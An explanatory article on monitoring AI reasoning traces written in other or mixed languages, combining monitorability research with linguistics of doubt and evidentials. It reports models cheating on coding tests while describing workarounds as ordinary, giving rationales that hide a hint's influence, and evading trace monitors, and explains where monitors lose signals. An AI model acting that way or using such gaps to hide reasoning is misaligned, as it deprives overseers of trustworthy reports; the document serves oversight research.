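# Monitoring AI Reasoning Traces Written in Other or Mixed Languages

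## What a reasoning trace is and how it is monitored

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate steps before it gives an answer. These steps are its reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought. On a hard arithmetic problem, the trace may contain a first attempt, a correction, a check by another method and some hesitation between two results, while the answer may be a single line.

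Developers teach models to write reasoning traces mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the attempts that end in a high-scoring answer more likely. According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, the company puts no direct pressure on the trace's style or content at this stage. The trace only has to help the model reach a high-scoring answer. Developers read traces because they can therefore contain things that the answer omits, such as a doubt, a guess or a plan to cheat on a test. A monitor is a program, model or person that reads traces for signs of doubt, error or misconduct.

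The question, the trace and the answer can be in different languages. Suppose a user asks in Portuguese how much of a medicine a child may take, and the model works out the dose in English and replies in Portuguese. The prompt language and the answer language are Portuguese, but the thinking language is English, and someone who sees only the question and the reply can't tell. A trace can also change language partway through, which researchers call language mixing.

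Outsiders often cannot see the trace. When Guan and colleagues compared models from several companies, they left out Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 series and Anthropic's Claude 4 series, whose programming interfaces returned only a summary of the reasoning. A "probably" in a summary may not correspond to anything in the original trace, and the summary may be in a different language.

### Three kinds of monitor

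The simplest monitor is a program that counts how often expressions from a fixed list, such as "maybe", "wait" or "I'm not sure", occur in a trace. A high count suggests uncertainty. The method takes very little compute and anyone can inspect it, but it misses expressions that aren't on the list.

A language model can read the trace instead. It receives the trace and a question, such as whether a hint in the prompt influenced the answer, and returns a verdict or a score. Such a monitor can detect doubt or intent that no single word reveals, if it understands the text.

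Probes use the model's activations instead of its text. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes and writes each piece of text. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples which patterns of activation go with, say, a wrong answer. Running one requires access to the model's internals, so in practice only the developer can use probes, unless the model's weights are public.

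OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that combines these methods to monitor the company's internal traffic. From bottom to top, the layers are activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and human responders.

### Monitorability and faithfulness

Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a given property of a model's behaviour, here from its trace. Guan and colleagues stress that it depends on both the model, which has to output the relevant information, and the monitor, which has to be able to extract it. In their example, a model's output is faithful but in French, so it is unmonitorable for a monitor that does not understand French, even though it may contain everything the monitor needs. The same text would be monitorable for a monitor that reads French.

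Faithfulness is a different property: how far a trace reflects the process that produced the answer. The French trace is faithful but still does not help the monitor. An unfaithful trace, on the other hand, can sometimes be enough for a monitor. Suppose a prompt contains a multiple-choice question and a note that a professor favours option D. The model picks D because of the note. Its trace mentions the note with approval and then lays out a long calculation that had no effect on the choice. The trace is a poor account of how the model arrived at D, but a monitor whose only task is to tell whether the note influenced the answer can get it right, because the trace mentions the note. Guan and colleagues argue that most practical oversight needs only this much. Whether faithfulness varies with the thinking language is a separate empirical question.

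*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) divides monitorability into coverage (whether the trace contains the reasoning behind the output) and legibility (whether a reader can follow it). In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) had a language model score both from 0 to 4 and took the geometric mean, so that a trace that fails on either gets a low score. They then trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to write shorter traces. Its combined score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 3.794 to 3.480. Further training that rewarded traces for being informative about the output recovered 56.3% of the loss and kept 80.2% of the reduction in length.

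### The case for reading traces

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, sets out the standard case for monitoring reasoning traces. Its main argument is based on the architecture of current models. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks that pass information upwards through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text they write. The result of a late layer can return to an early one only through the written text, so a long enough chain of dependent steps must pass through the trace, which serves as working memory. People can read the trace because models learn from human writing and tend to use words there in their ordinary senses.

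This argument from necessity covers only hard tasks. Korbak and colleagues add an argument from habit, which is that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Traces of misbehaving models have contained plain phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". Korbak and colleagues do not know how much of monitoring's success so far depends on necessity and how much on habit, which matters because a habit is easier to lose.

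Korbak and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in this kind of monitoring. Some reasoning happens in the model's activations and is never written down, so a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of a harmless model. Some dangerous acts may need little reasoning. Training can also make traces less useful to monitors, for instance by rewarding short or inoffensive ones, and so can new architectures that reason in numbers instead of words. Heavier reinforcement learning might make traces drift away from "legible English", as earlier language models did under similar training. However, a trace that drifts into fluent Chinese is still legible to anyone who reads Chinese. They ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results in their system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) and consider them when deciding what to train and release.

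### OpenAI's tests

Guan and colleagues built the most widely used set of measurements, which has 13 evaluations in 24 environments according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). Every test needs a known correct answer to check the monitor against, and there are three ways to get one.

*Intervention tests* change one thing in the prompt and check whether the model's behaviour changes. The monitor must tell whether the change to the prompt influenced the model. In one test, the prompt for a medical case includes the patient's own guess at the diagnosis. In another, the model has to judge who was in the wrong in a story about a personal conflict, and the prompt presents the user as the story's author.

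*Process tests* use problems that can be solved in only a few ways. One problem is to calculate a muon's speed from its average lifetime and the distance it travels. Experts listed three methods, each relying on named results from relativity. A model that answers correctly almost certainly used one of these methods, and the monitor has to find it in the trace.

*Outcome-property tests* check a monitor against something the result proves. For example, if a model's program passes the tests for an impossible coding task, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should find evidence of that.

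The score is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases that it does not flag. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, one that flips a coin scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 1. Unlike plain accuracy, the score does not change merely because one model misbehaves more often than another.

Intervention tests need a correction because a model may have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it picks that answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71% of the matching answers. A monitor scores 100% for sensitivity if it flags at least 71% of the matching answers, and 50% if it flags half that many. This is lenient, since the hint may have caused a larger share, but nobody can tell whether it caused any particular answer.

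Most of the models were fairly monitorable, though not perfectly. Monitors that saw only the trace did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and longer traces were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also reports that asking follow-up questions, such as whether the model had used the hint, produced further information, with more of it in the new trace than in the new answer. Monitors did poorly on the test built on personal conflicts, where they seldom detected that the model was siding with the user. To check the tests themselves, Guan and colleagues rewarded one model for writing uninformative traces. Its score dropped sharply, and some of its traces shrank to filler words such as "Weasel".

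It is unclear how much of this carries over to other languages. The sources that Guan and colleagues name are largely English: AIME, an American mathematics competition; GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; and anecdotes from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole. They sort their environments by test type and kind of behaviour, not by language, and the monitor that cannot read French is only a thought experiment. None of the listed environments tests whether a monitor can judge how sure the model was. They also used only OpenAI models as monitors, and warn that OpenAI's good results may be partly due to "shared grammars or idiosyncrasies" between the monitor and the model it reads. If this can happen between two models working in English, an obvious next test is to change the language.

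Part of the set is public, and other developers have used it. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports similar monitorability for DiffusionGemma and the corresponding Gemma model, although DiffusionGemma writes shorter traces. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam matches the open-weight model GLM-5.3-Flash on the process tests. These comparisons share any gaps in how the tests cover language.

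### What newer models have changed

The 2025 results were encouraging, but those from late 2026 are less so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decrease in trace monitorability from earlier models. Most of the gap between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, comes from shorter traces that omit or weaken the evidence, including more traces that are empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closes for longer traces, but not everywhere. When a prompt included the patient's own diagnosis, Astra's answers shifted towards it while the trace gave a rationale that looked independent.

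In the card's impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code modularization, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing the constraint. The monitor missed more of Astra's cases, partly because of where it set the boundary for flagging a case and partly because of Astra's milder phrasing. A change of register therefore affected a capable monitor even within English. OpenAI does not regard the phrasing as necessarily deliberate.

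The argument from necessity has also weakened, because models no longer need a trace for some tasks that once required one. The UK AI Security Institute, whose results appear in the same card, estimated the length of mathematics problem each model can solve without writing a trace, measured by the time a person would need. The estimate was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra.

In 2025 Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did no material harm to monitorability in two large training runs. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) is less reassuring. It finds that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase a model's control over its own trace, and the researchers expect monitoring to get harder as models grow more capable. They measured proxies, not monitorability itself. But the overview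 of the GPT-6.2 card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), supports their concern by reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitors in some tests. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes that trace monitoring has lost its value where it matters most, or soon will. OpenAI does not go that far, and still finds that monitors catch much more when they see both traces and actions. Much of this evidence concerns models hiding misconduct, often under instructions to do so. A model that is merely unsure has no such instructions, but a shorter trace still leaves less room for its doubts.

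### Where a sign of doubt can be lost

Anwar and colleagues describe monitoring as a kind of reuse. Training shapes the trace to produce a good answer, and the monitor then uses it for another purpose. This works only if the trace contains the right information in a form the monitor can use. When the trace is in another language, a sign of doubt can therefore disappear at any of four steps.

1. The model may not write it. Its activations may favour two results almost equally while the trace sets down one of them without comment. No reader of the text can recover what was never there, though a probe might.

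2. The language may mark it in a way that the monitor does not expect. In German, "Das Ergebnis ist wohl 12" means that the result is probably 12. The only sign of doubt is the small word "wohl", which a list of English expressions does not contain.

3. A translation may drop it. If an operator first puts the trace into English, "The result is 12" is a fluent sentence with the right number in it, and the doubt is gone before the monitor starts.

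4. The monitor may misread what does arrive. "Wohl" can also mean "well", as in feeling well, so a program that counts every instance will find doubt where there is none. A language model may recognise the word and still give it too little weight, much as the monitor in OpenAI's coding tests passed over a mildly worded admission.

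## How languages mark doubt and the source of knowledge

English speakers mostly express doubt with separate words, such as "maybe", "probably" or "I think". Many other languages also use verb endings, particles at the end of the sentence, or a special verb form for reported speech. Some of these devices show how sure the speaker is, while others show how the speaker learned something. A reader who confuses the two may think a speaker doubts a claim when the speaker is only saying that they heard it from someone else.

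### How sure and how known

Linguists call the marking of certainty *epistemic modality*. "John may be at home" and "John must be at home" make the same claim with different degrees of confidence. An epistemic marker is any word, phrase or affix that shows how certain the speaker is. Weakeners, such as "maybe", lower the expressed certainty, and strengtheners, such as "definitely", raise it.

*Evidentiality* is the marking of how a speaker knows something, and a grammatical marker that does this is called an *evidential*. De Haan's *Semantic Distinctions of Evidentiality*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures, gives two Turkish examples. *Ahmet geldi* and *Ahmet gelmiş* both mean "Ahmet came", but the ending *-di* shows that the speaker witnessed the arrival, while *-miş* shows that the speaker did not.

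Either property can change while the other stays fixed. In an example from de Haan, in *Evidentiality and Epistemic Modality* (1999), the evidence is a light in John's house. A speaker who sees it can say "John is at home, because the light is on", but can also say "must be" or "may be". The evidence is the same each time, and only the speaker's confidence in the conclusion differs. Cuzco Quechua, a language of Peru, can vary the source instead. Faller (2002), in *Semantics and Pragmatics of Evidentials in Cuzco Quechua*, gives three versions of "It is raining":

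- *Para-sha-n-mi*: the speaker sees that it is raining.
- *Para-sha-n-si*: someone has told the speaker that it is raining.
- *Para-sha-n-chá*: the speaker is guessing or working it out.

All three sentences share the verb *para-* ("rain"), a marker for an action in progress and a third-person ending. De Haan distinguishes epistemic markers, which speakers use to evaluate the evidence and show how confident they are, from evidentials, which they use to say that there is evidence without interpreting it. The last Quechua sentence does not fit this division neatly, since someone who guesses is usually also unsure.

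### Where the markers go

The table shows several ways to qualify a statement about rain. Capitals stand for grammatical elements that have no single English equivalent.

| Language | Sentence | Piece by piece | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | It may be raining. | | Possible |
| Mandarin | 可能在下雨 (*kěnéng zài xià yǔ*) | possible IN-PROGRESS fall rain | It may be raining. |
| Mandarin | 在下雨吧 (*zài xià yǔ ba*) | IN-PROGRESS fall rain BA | It's raining, I suppose. |
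| Japanese | 雨が降っているだろう (*ame ga futte iru darō*) | rain SUBJECT falling is probably | It's probably raining. |
| Japanese | 雨が降っているそうだ (*ame ga futte iru sō da*) | rain SUBJECT falling is HEARSAY | I hear that it's raining. |
| German | Es regnet wohl. | it rains probably | It's probably raining. |
| German | Er sagt, es regne. | he says, it rain-REPORTED | He says that it's raining. |
| Turkish | Yağmur yağmış. | rain fall-UNWITNESSED | It rained, I gather or hear. |
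| Quechua | Para-sha-n-chá. | rain-IN-PROGRESS-3-GUESS | I guess it's raining. |

Adverbs and modal verbs are the markers of doubt most familiar to English readers, but readers can still misinterpret them in another language. In Mandarin, 可能 (*kěnéng*) means "possible" or "possibly", and 不可能 (*bù kěnéng*) means "impossible". Adding 大 (*dà*) gives 不大可能 (*bù dà kěnéng*, literally "not greatly possible"), which means "unlikely".

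Markers at the end of a sentence often have other uses. Mandarin *ba* softens a statement into a supposition, but it is also used for suggestions, as in 走吧 (*zǒu ba*, "let's go"). The meaning of Japanese *sō da* depends on the form of the verb before it. Changing one vowel turns the report *ame ga furu sō da* ("I hear it will rain") into a judgement from appearances, *ame ga furisō da* ("it looks like rain").

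German has a verb form for reported speech. A newspaper might write *Der Minister sagte, er sei krank. Er habe Fieber.* ("The minister said he was ill. He had a fever, he said.") The second German sentence has no verb of saying, so only the form *habe*, instead of the usual *hat*, shows that the fever is the minister's claim and not the newspaper's. German can also mark a report with a modal verb. In an example that de Haan takes from the linguist Frank Palmer, *Er soll steinreich sein* means "He is said to be extremely rich", although *sollen* more often corresponds to "should" or "be supposed to".

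In Turkish, the evidential marker is part of the verb's past-tense ending. The Quechua markers are enclitics, short elements that attach to the end of almost any kind of word. In *Pilar-qa t'anta-ta-n mikhu-rqa-n* ("Pilar ate bread"), the evidential marker is the *-n* on the word for bread, a short form of *-mi*. The *-n* on the verb is an ordinary third-person ending. A program that searched for *-n* would find both and could tell them apart only by analysing the sentence.

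### How common evidentials are

In de Haan's sample of 418 languages for the World Atlas of Language Structures, 237 (57%) have grammatical evidentials and 181 have none. Among those with evidentials, 166 have only indirect ones, which mark inference or report, and 71 have both direct and indirect ones. No language in the sample has only direct evidentials.

These numbers depend on what counts as a grammatical evidential. De Haan includes auxiliary verbs and particles but leaves out adverbs such as "reportedly" and clauses such as "it is said that". Dutch therefore qualifies because of the verb *moeten*, while English does not, even though its speakers can easily name their sources. Grammatical evidentials are almost absent from Africa. Languages with only indirect evidentials are common in Europe, where they are mostly Germanic. Languages with both direct and indirect evidentials cluster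 in the western United States, the western Amazon, the Caucasus and the Himalayas. Many of the languages with the richest systems have few speakers, so there is little text for training a model. Turkish, with tens of millions of speakers, is much more likely to appear in a reasoning trace.

A companion chapter by de Haan, *Coding of Evidentiality*, sorts the same languages by the form of the marker. The marker is a verbal affix or clitic in 131 languages, a separate particle in 65, part of the tense system in 24 and a modal element in 7, with 10 mixed cases. So in about two thirds of the languages with evidentials, the marker is attached to another word or part of the tense system rather than a separate word.

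The linguist Alexandra Aikhenvald, in the book *Evidentiality* (2004), classifies systems by the number of choices they offer.

- **Two choices.** Turkish separates witnessed from unwitnessed past events. The ending *-miş* covers both inference and report, so *Ahmet gelmiş* suits a speaker who has noticed Ahmet's coat in the hall and also one who has had a phone call about the arrival.
- **Three choices.** Cuzco Quechua separates direct evidence, conjecture and report.
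- **Four choices.** Tucano, a language of the north-western Amazon, separates what the speaker saw, what the speaker perceived by another sense, what the speaker inferred and what someone else reported.
- **Five or more choices.** Tuyuca, a relative of Tucano, also separates an inference from visible signs from an assumption. A few languages, such as Foe in Papua New Guinea, make further distinctions.

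The categories do not always match the ones English speakers use every day. De Haan's Tuyuca examples use the same non-visual evidential for "The motor roared", which the speaker heard, and "My stomach hurts", which the speaker felt. Speakers developed these systems for human senses and conversation, so it isn't obvious which category should apply when a model has read a file, added two numbers or received a result from another program.

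### When the plain form carries information

An English speaker can leave the source of a statement open. Someone could say "The train left at nine" after watching it go, reading the timetable or hearing about it from a friend. A Turkish speaker who wants the simple past has to choose between the two endings, so the direct ending also carries information.

Very few languages require such a choice in every sentence. According to de Haan, Tuyuca is the only clear case, though some of its relatives may be similar. Even a Tuyuca sentence about a possibility contains an evidential. *Wáa-bo-ku*, "I may go", consists of the verb "go", a marker of possibility and an ending for assumed knowledge. Speakers mark uncertainty and source in separate parts of the word, and they must mark the source whatever else the sentence expresses.

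In some languages, speakers indicate direct evidence by using no marker. Hixkaryana, a Carib language of Brazil, has one particle for hearsay and another for inference, and a sentence with neither apparently conveys that the speaker has direct evidence. In Dutch, by contrast, a sentence without *moeten* gives no indication of where the information came from.

Cuzco Quechua falls between these two. Its speakers may omit the evidential, but *Pilar-qa t'anta-ta mikhu-rqa-n* ("Pilar ate bread") still suggests that the speaker saw Pilar eat. The speakers Faller consulted felt that adding *-mi* made the sentence more emphatic. In a passage consisting only of reports, however, listeners take the same unmarked sentence as another report. Faller concludes that the suggestion of direct evidence is an implicature, which listeners infer from the absence of a marker and drop when the context suggests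 another source.

An absent marker can therefore establish direct evidence, merely suggest it, or mean nothing, depending on the language. A monitor that scores only the markers it finds will treat these cases alike. The difference could matter for detecting misconduct as well as doubt. If a model writes in Turkish that a program passed its tests, the direct ending suggests that the model ran the tests or saw the output, while *-miş* suggests that it inferred the result or took it from someone else. An English trace can leave this out. The clue is useful only if the model chooses its endings roughly as Turkish speakers do. Evidentials also tend to occur in statements about real events, especially past ones, so there are fewer places for them in a calculation.

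### Whether evidentials express certainty

A marker of second-hand knowledge does not necessarily make a claim less certain. But people often trust their own eyes more than rumours, and several linguists have built this into their definition of evidentials. Palmer treated evidentiality as part of epistemic modality, and Zygmunt Frajzyngier thought it "rather obvious" that different ways of learning something correspond to different degrees of certainty. De Haan gives the implied ranking, from most to least believable: seeing, hearing, other senses, inference, report. If this ranking were right, a monitor could read the Turkish *-miş* as "maybe" and lose very little meaning.

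De Haan argues that evidentials are neutral about truth unless the speaker adds something. The Dutch sentence *Het moet een goede film zijn* can mean "It is said to be a good film". A speaker can add either "and I am convinced of it" or "but I have my doubts about that" without sounding contradictory. If *moeten* already expressed doubt, the first addition would sound odd.

Western Tarahumara, a language of Mexico, shows the same thing within single words. Its suffix *-ra* marks a report, as in "They say it is he". Speakers can add a suffix for truth, as in "They say he burned it and it's probably true", or one for doubt, as in "Someone said he went but he did not". They would have little use for these extra suffixes if *-ra* already showed how sure they were. De Haan also cites descriptions of Kashaya Pomo, from California, and Coos, from Oregon. Kashaya Pomo speakers are described as presenting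 every statement marked with an evidential as certain, and Coos as having an inferential particle for events that happened beyond doubt but whose cause the speaker does not know.

De Haan uses negation to distinguish evidentials from epistemic modals. The Dutch sentence *Het moet geen goede film zijn* can mean "It is said not to be a good film", but not "It is not said to be a good film". The negation applies to the film, not the report. To negate the modal itself, a Dutch speaker has to switch to *hoeven* ("need"), and the reportative meaning disappears. De Haan finds the same restriction in other languages. Evidentials and epistemic modals also differ in their histories, since evidentials often come from past tenses or verbs of saying and only occasionally from words for probability.

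These examples show that an evidential need not express a degree of certainty, though some may. De Haan accepts that the categories sometimes overlap. *Moeten* marked probability before it came to mark report, and in the Californian language Patwin, a suffix related to a marker of sensory evidence now marks uncertain knowledge. The grammatical tests also give different results in different languages. Faller (2006), in *Evidentiality and Epistemic Modality at the Semantics/Pragmatics Interface*, notes that the German reportative *sollen* can occur inside an "if" clause, whereas the Cuzco Quechua evidentials cannot.

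#### Quechua: one system, different answers

In Faller's analysis of Cuzco Quechua, whether speakers can disbelieve what they are saying depends on the marker they use. A speaker can say *Para-sha-n-si*, with the report marker *-si*, and add "But I don't believe it". The same addition makes no sense after *-mi* or *-chá*. The report marker is thus compatible with complete belief, complete disbelief and anything between them.

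Faller explains this by what a speaker does in uttering each sentence. Someone who simply asserts a claim is sincere only if they believe it. Adding *-mi* also requires the speaker to have the best possible grounds for the claim. With *-chá*, the speaker asserts only that the claim may be true, and believes this because of their own reasoning. With *-si*, the speaker presents the claim for consideration without asserting it, and the only condition is that someone other than the speaker and the listener has asserted it. On this account, *-si* is purely an evidential, while *-chá* is both an evidential and an epistemic marker.

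"Best possible grounds" covers more than eyewitness evidence. A Quechua speaker who has never left Peru can use *-mi* in "In Africa, there are elephants" if they learned it from an authority, such as a teacher, and know enough to expand on it. Someone who had only heard the sentence once would use *-si*. But a person watching a magician does not use *-mi* for what they see if they doubt that it is real. Some linguists have concluded from such cases that *-mi* marks certainty. Faller replies that a plain statement without *-mi* would be just as inappropriate there, so the certainty comes from asserting something and not from *-mi*.

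Quechua has other markers for how certain the speaker is. *Para-sha-n-puni* means "It is certainly raining" and *Para-sha-n-man* means "It might be raining". Both *-puni* and *-man* can combine with the evidentials, and the combinations can be ambiguous. A sentence about Pilar being at school that contains both *-man* and *-si* can mean either that someone told the speaker Pilar may be there, or that someone said Pilar is there and the speaker considers this possible. A monitor would want to know whether the doubt is the source's or the speaker's.

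Some researchers dispute the details of Faller's analysis, and Faller has also revised it. Faller (2011) analysed evidentials using possible worlds, the standard tool for analysing words like "might". In this account, a set of facts determines which possibilities to consider, and a standard ranks them. Inferential evidentials need the ranking, while the others only restrict the set of facts. This version still treats evidentiality and epistemic modality as distinct concepts. In *The Non-Evidential Meaning of the Tena Kichwa 'Direct Evidential'*, Grzech found that neither direct evidence nor best possible grounds describes the meaning of the corresponding marker in a related variety from the Ecuadorian Amazon. A rule for interpreting *-mi* in Cuzco may therefore fail in another Quechuan language.

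#### Turkish: source and trust

The traditional account of Turkish associates the ending *-DI* with direct evidence and *-mIş* with inference or report. Linguists capitalize the sounds that change to fit the rest of the word. "Saw" is *gör-dü* with the direct ending and *gör-müş* with the indirect one, and "came" is *gel-di* or *gel-miş*.

That account does not easily explain why Turkish speakers routinely use *-DI* for well-established history, as in *Atatürk 1881'de doğdu* ("Atatürk was born in 1881"), though no living speaker witnessed the birth. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, describe a long debate over whether *-DI* is a true direct evidential. It may instead be an ordinary past tense that listeners associate with direct knowledge in typical contexts.

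Karakaş and Şimşek adopt Anastasia Giannakidou and Alda Mari's account, which separates the source of information from the speaker's commitment to it. If a claim is true in every possible world that the speaker's information leaves open, the information supports full commitment. If the claim is true in only some of those worlds, the speaker can lean towards it but is not fully committed. A trustworthy source can move the speaker from partial to full commitment, and so make *-DI* more natural even for something the speaker only heard about.

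Their best example compares two second-hand sources that differ only in how much one would trust them: "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water…" and "According to the lady next door, the water…". A speaker could finish either sentence with *kesildi* or *kesilmiş*, both meaning "was cut off". In their experiment, native speakers used *-DI* forms like *kesildi* relatively more often after trusted sources, which suggests that the choice doesn't depend only on the type of source.

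This supports a link between the endings and commitment, but it does not show that *-mIş* simply means "maybe" in Turkish. Cornillie (2009), in *Evidentiality and epistemic modality*, offers a way to reconcile the two sides by arguing that people infer certainty from an evidential based on how they judge the source, and that a source's reliability should not automatically count as the speaker's commitment. It would therefore be wrong to convert every indirect marker into a fixed amount of doubt. Such a rule would be reasonable for Quechua *-chá* but would fail for *-si*, and applying it to Turkish *-mIş* would require the surrounding text.

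### How people read words of probability

Plain words such as "likely" may be no safer a guide to doubt than evidentials. The best evidence on these words comes from climate science. The United Nations body that assesses climate research, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), gives its probability terms fixed meanings. In its reports, "very likely" means a chance above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

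Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarises a study that Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson published in 2014, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 24 countries, in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports containing the four terms above. For each sentence, they estimated the probability it was meant to convey, with a lower and an upper bound. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One saw the terms without numbers but had the IPCC's conversion table available. The other saw the numerical range beside each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

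In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that the vast majority gave a probability of around 70% for one sentence with "very likely". Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) gives 41% as the public's average reading of "very unlikely". Adding numbers to the words raised the share of readings that matched the IPCC's definitions from 27% to 40%, according to a SciDev.Net news report by Verma, Howgego and Padma. The numbers also made readings more similar across languages.

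Part of the mismatch may have little to do with the words, because some participants may have let their own views about the climate affect their estimates despite instructions not to, as Budescu told Verma and colleagues. The IPCC's definitions are also unusually strict. In the same survey, participants gave the numbers they attach to the four terms in daily use, without any climate sentence. Budescu and other colleagues used the American answers to set new ranges, which matched about 40% of British and Australian readings of the IPCC sentences, compared with 26% for the official ranges. Most readings still fell outside the new ranges, even among people who shared a language.

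#### Britain and China

*Lost in translation* (Harris, Corner and colleagues, 2013) compared two languages more directly, without the climate sentences. It asked people in Britain and China what probability an expert would mean by each of the IPCC's seven terms. The first study used 110 psychology students in London and 84 in Shandong. The second recruited 80 people in a London park and 105 in a park in Jinan, a large Chinese city.

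In both studies, the median Chinese estimate was 50% for the term for "likely" and 70% for the term for "very likely". A Chinese reader may therefore take "likely" to mean an even chance, when the IPCC uses it for a better than two-in-three chance. Among the students, Chinese estimates for the terms other than "as likely as not" were on average about 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 32 for British estimates. Only 6% of the Chinese students and 37% of the British students put all seven terms in the IPCC's order.

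In the parks, the difference was reversed for "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely", which British participants read as closer to the middle than Chinese participants did. Harris and colleagues suspect that the word "exceptionally" misled some British participants, since they overheard one planning to give a high number because the word sounded very positive. A general rule that Chinese terms are weaker than English ones would be wrong for these two phrases.

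Their first study also found a translation error. The IPCC used "unlikely" to mean a probability of up to one in three, but the term in its 2007 Chinese report literally meant "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students read it as a probability of zero. Harris and colleagues replaced it with 不大可能 for their main comparison.

Comparisons like this one don't show whether people differ because of the words or because of the habits they bring to them. Doupnik and Richter (2003), in *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions*, tried to separate the two by asking accountants to judge terms from international accounting standards. Americans judged the English terms, one group of German speakers judged the German versions, and another group of German speakers judged the English ones. A difference between the two German-speaking groups would point to an effect of translation, while a difference between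 the Americans and the German speakers who read the same English terms would point to an effect of what they call language-culture. They found both effects, and the language-culture effect was more pervasive.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) notes in its review of earlier research that Japanese speakers tend to hedge by default, so a Japanese "I think" may be a weaker sign of doubt than its English translation suggests. All of this research concerns human speakers and readers, so it cannot show what probability a model attaches to 可能 or "likely" when it writes a trace. It does show that a threshold based on how English speakers use their words will not necessarily suit another language, even when a dictionary treats the words as equivalent.

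## How language models use doubt markers in different languages

Language models learn their phrases from human writing, so a model may hedge more in a language whose speakers hedge more. Rathi and colleagues tested this by asking models the same questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. GPT-4o expressed doubt in most of its Japanese comments on its own answers, but in almost none of its English ones.

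### Elicited markers in five languages

The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models that covers 57 subjects. The researchers took an existing Japanese translation of part of it and used machine translation to produce French, German and Mandarin versions. This gave them the same 7,494 questions in each language. They tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1.

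Models rarely express confidence unless prompted to, so each prompt began with ten solved questions, each with a comment such as "It might be B" or "It's definitely D". Five comments expressed doubt and five expressed certainty, using the phrases that crowdworkers in the prompt's language had suggested most often. Three human raters per language scored GPT-4o's phrases on a seven-point scale, which the researchers reduced to weak, moderate and strong. They trained classifiers on these ratings to score the Llama models' phrases.

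Weakeners made up 59% of GPT-4o's markers in Japanese, 9% in French and 4% in English. Strengtheners made up 80% of its markers in Mandarin, 53% in German and 42% in English. Linguists report a broadly similar pattern in human speakers, who hedge more in Japanese and use more strengtheners in German and Mandarin.

| Language | Attempts in which GPT-4o gave a marker | Wrong answers overall | Wrong answers among those with a strengthener |
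|---|---|---|---|
| English | 29% | 19% | 11% |
| French | 89% | 24% | 16% |
| German | 55% | 22% | 15% |
| Japanese | 77% | 23% | 15% |
| Mandarin | 23% | 24% | 18% |

GPT-4o was wrong in 11% of its English answers that contained strengtheners and 18% of its Mandarin ones. Much of this difference probably has little to do with the markers, since GPT-4o made more mistakes in Mandarin overall. In all five languages, answers with strengtheners were wrong less often than usual, but still far too often to justify the near-certainty those words express.

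The percentages for weakeners and strengtheners cover only answers that had a marker. In English and Mandarin, GPT-4o omitted the marker in more than two thirds of its attempts, despite the examples in the prompt. Half of those examples were hedged, so the percentages do not measure how often the model would hedge unprompted.

The labels also depend on native readers' judgment. Japanese raters scored *X da to omou* ("I think it's X") as weak, while French raters scored *Je pense que c'est X*, which has the same literal meaning, as moderate. Agreement between raters was only fair to moderate, and it was lowest in Mandarin. The markers come from one-line comments on answers, so they cannot show how often a current reasoning model hedges inside a trace.

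### What a weakener is worth as evidence

Suppose a monitor flags every answer that contains a weakener. Out of 100 GPT-4o answers that contain a marker, it would flag about 4 in English and 59 in Japanese. If these answers are wrong as often as GPT-4o's answers in general, about 19 of the English ones and 23 of the Japanese ones would be wrong. Although these error rates are similar, the monitor would miss at least 15 of the English errors because it raises only 4 flags, while at least 36 of its 59 Japanese flags would be false alarms because only 23 answers are wrong. If we also count answers without any marker, the monitor would flag roughly 1 in 100 English answers and 45 in 100 Japanese ones.

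Bayes' rule shows what determines the value of a flag:

P(wrong | weakener) = P(wrong) × P(weakener | wrong) ÷ P(weakener)

P(weakener) is the marker's base rate, or how often it occurs. In Japanese it is 0.59. Even if every wrong Japanese answer contained a weakener, finding one would raise the estimated chance of error only from 23% to 39% (0.23 × 1 ÷ 0.59). In English, where the base rate is 0.04, there is no such limit, because all the answers containing a weakener could be wrong.

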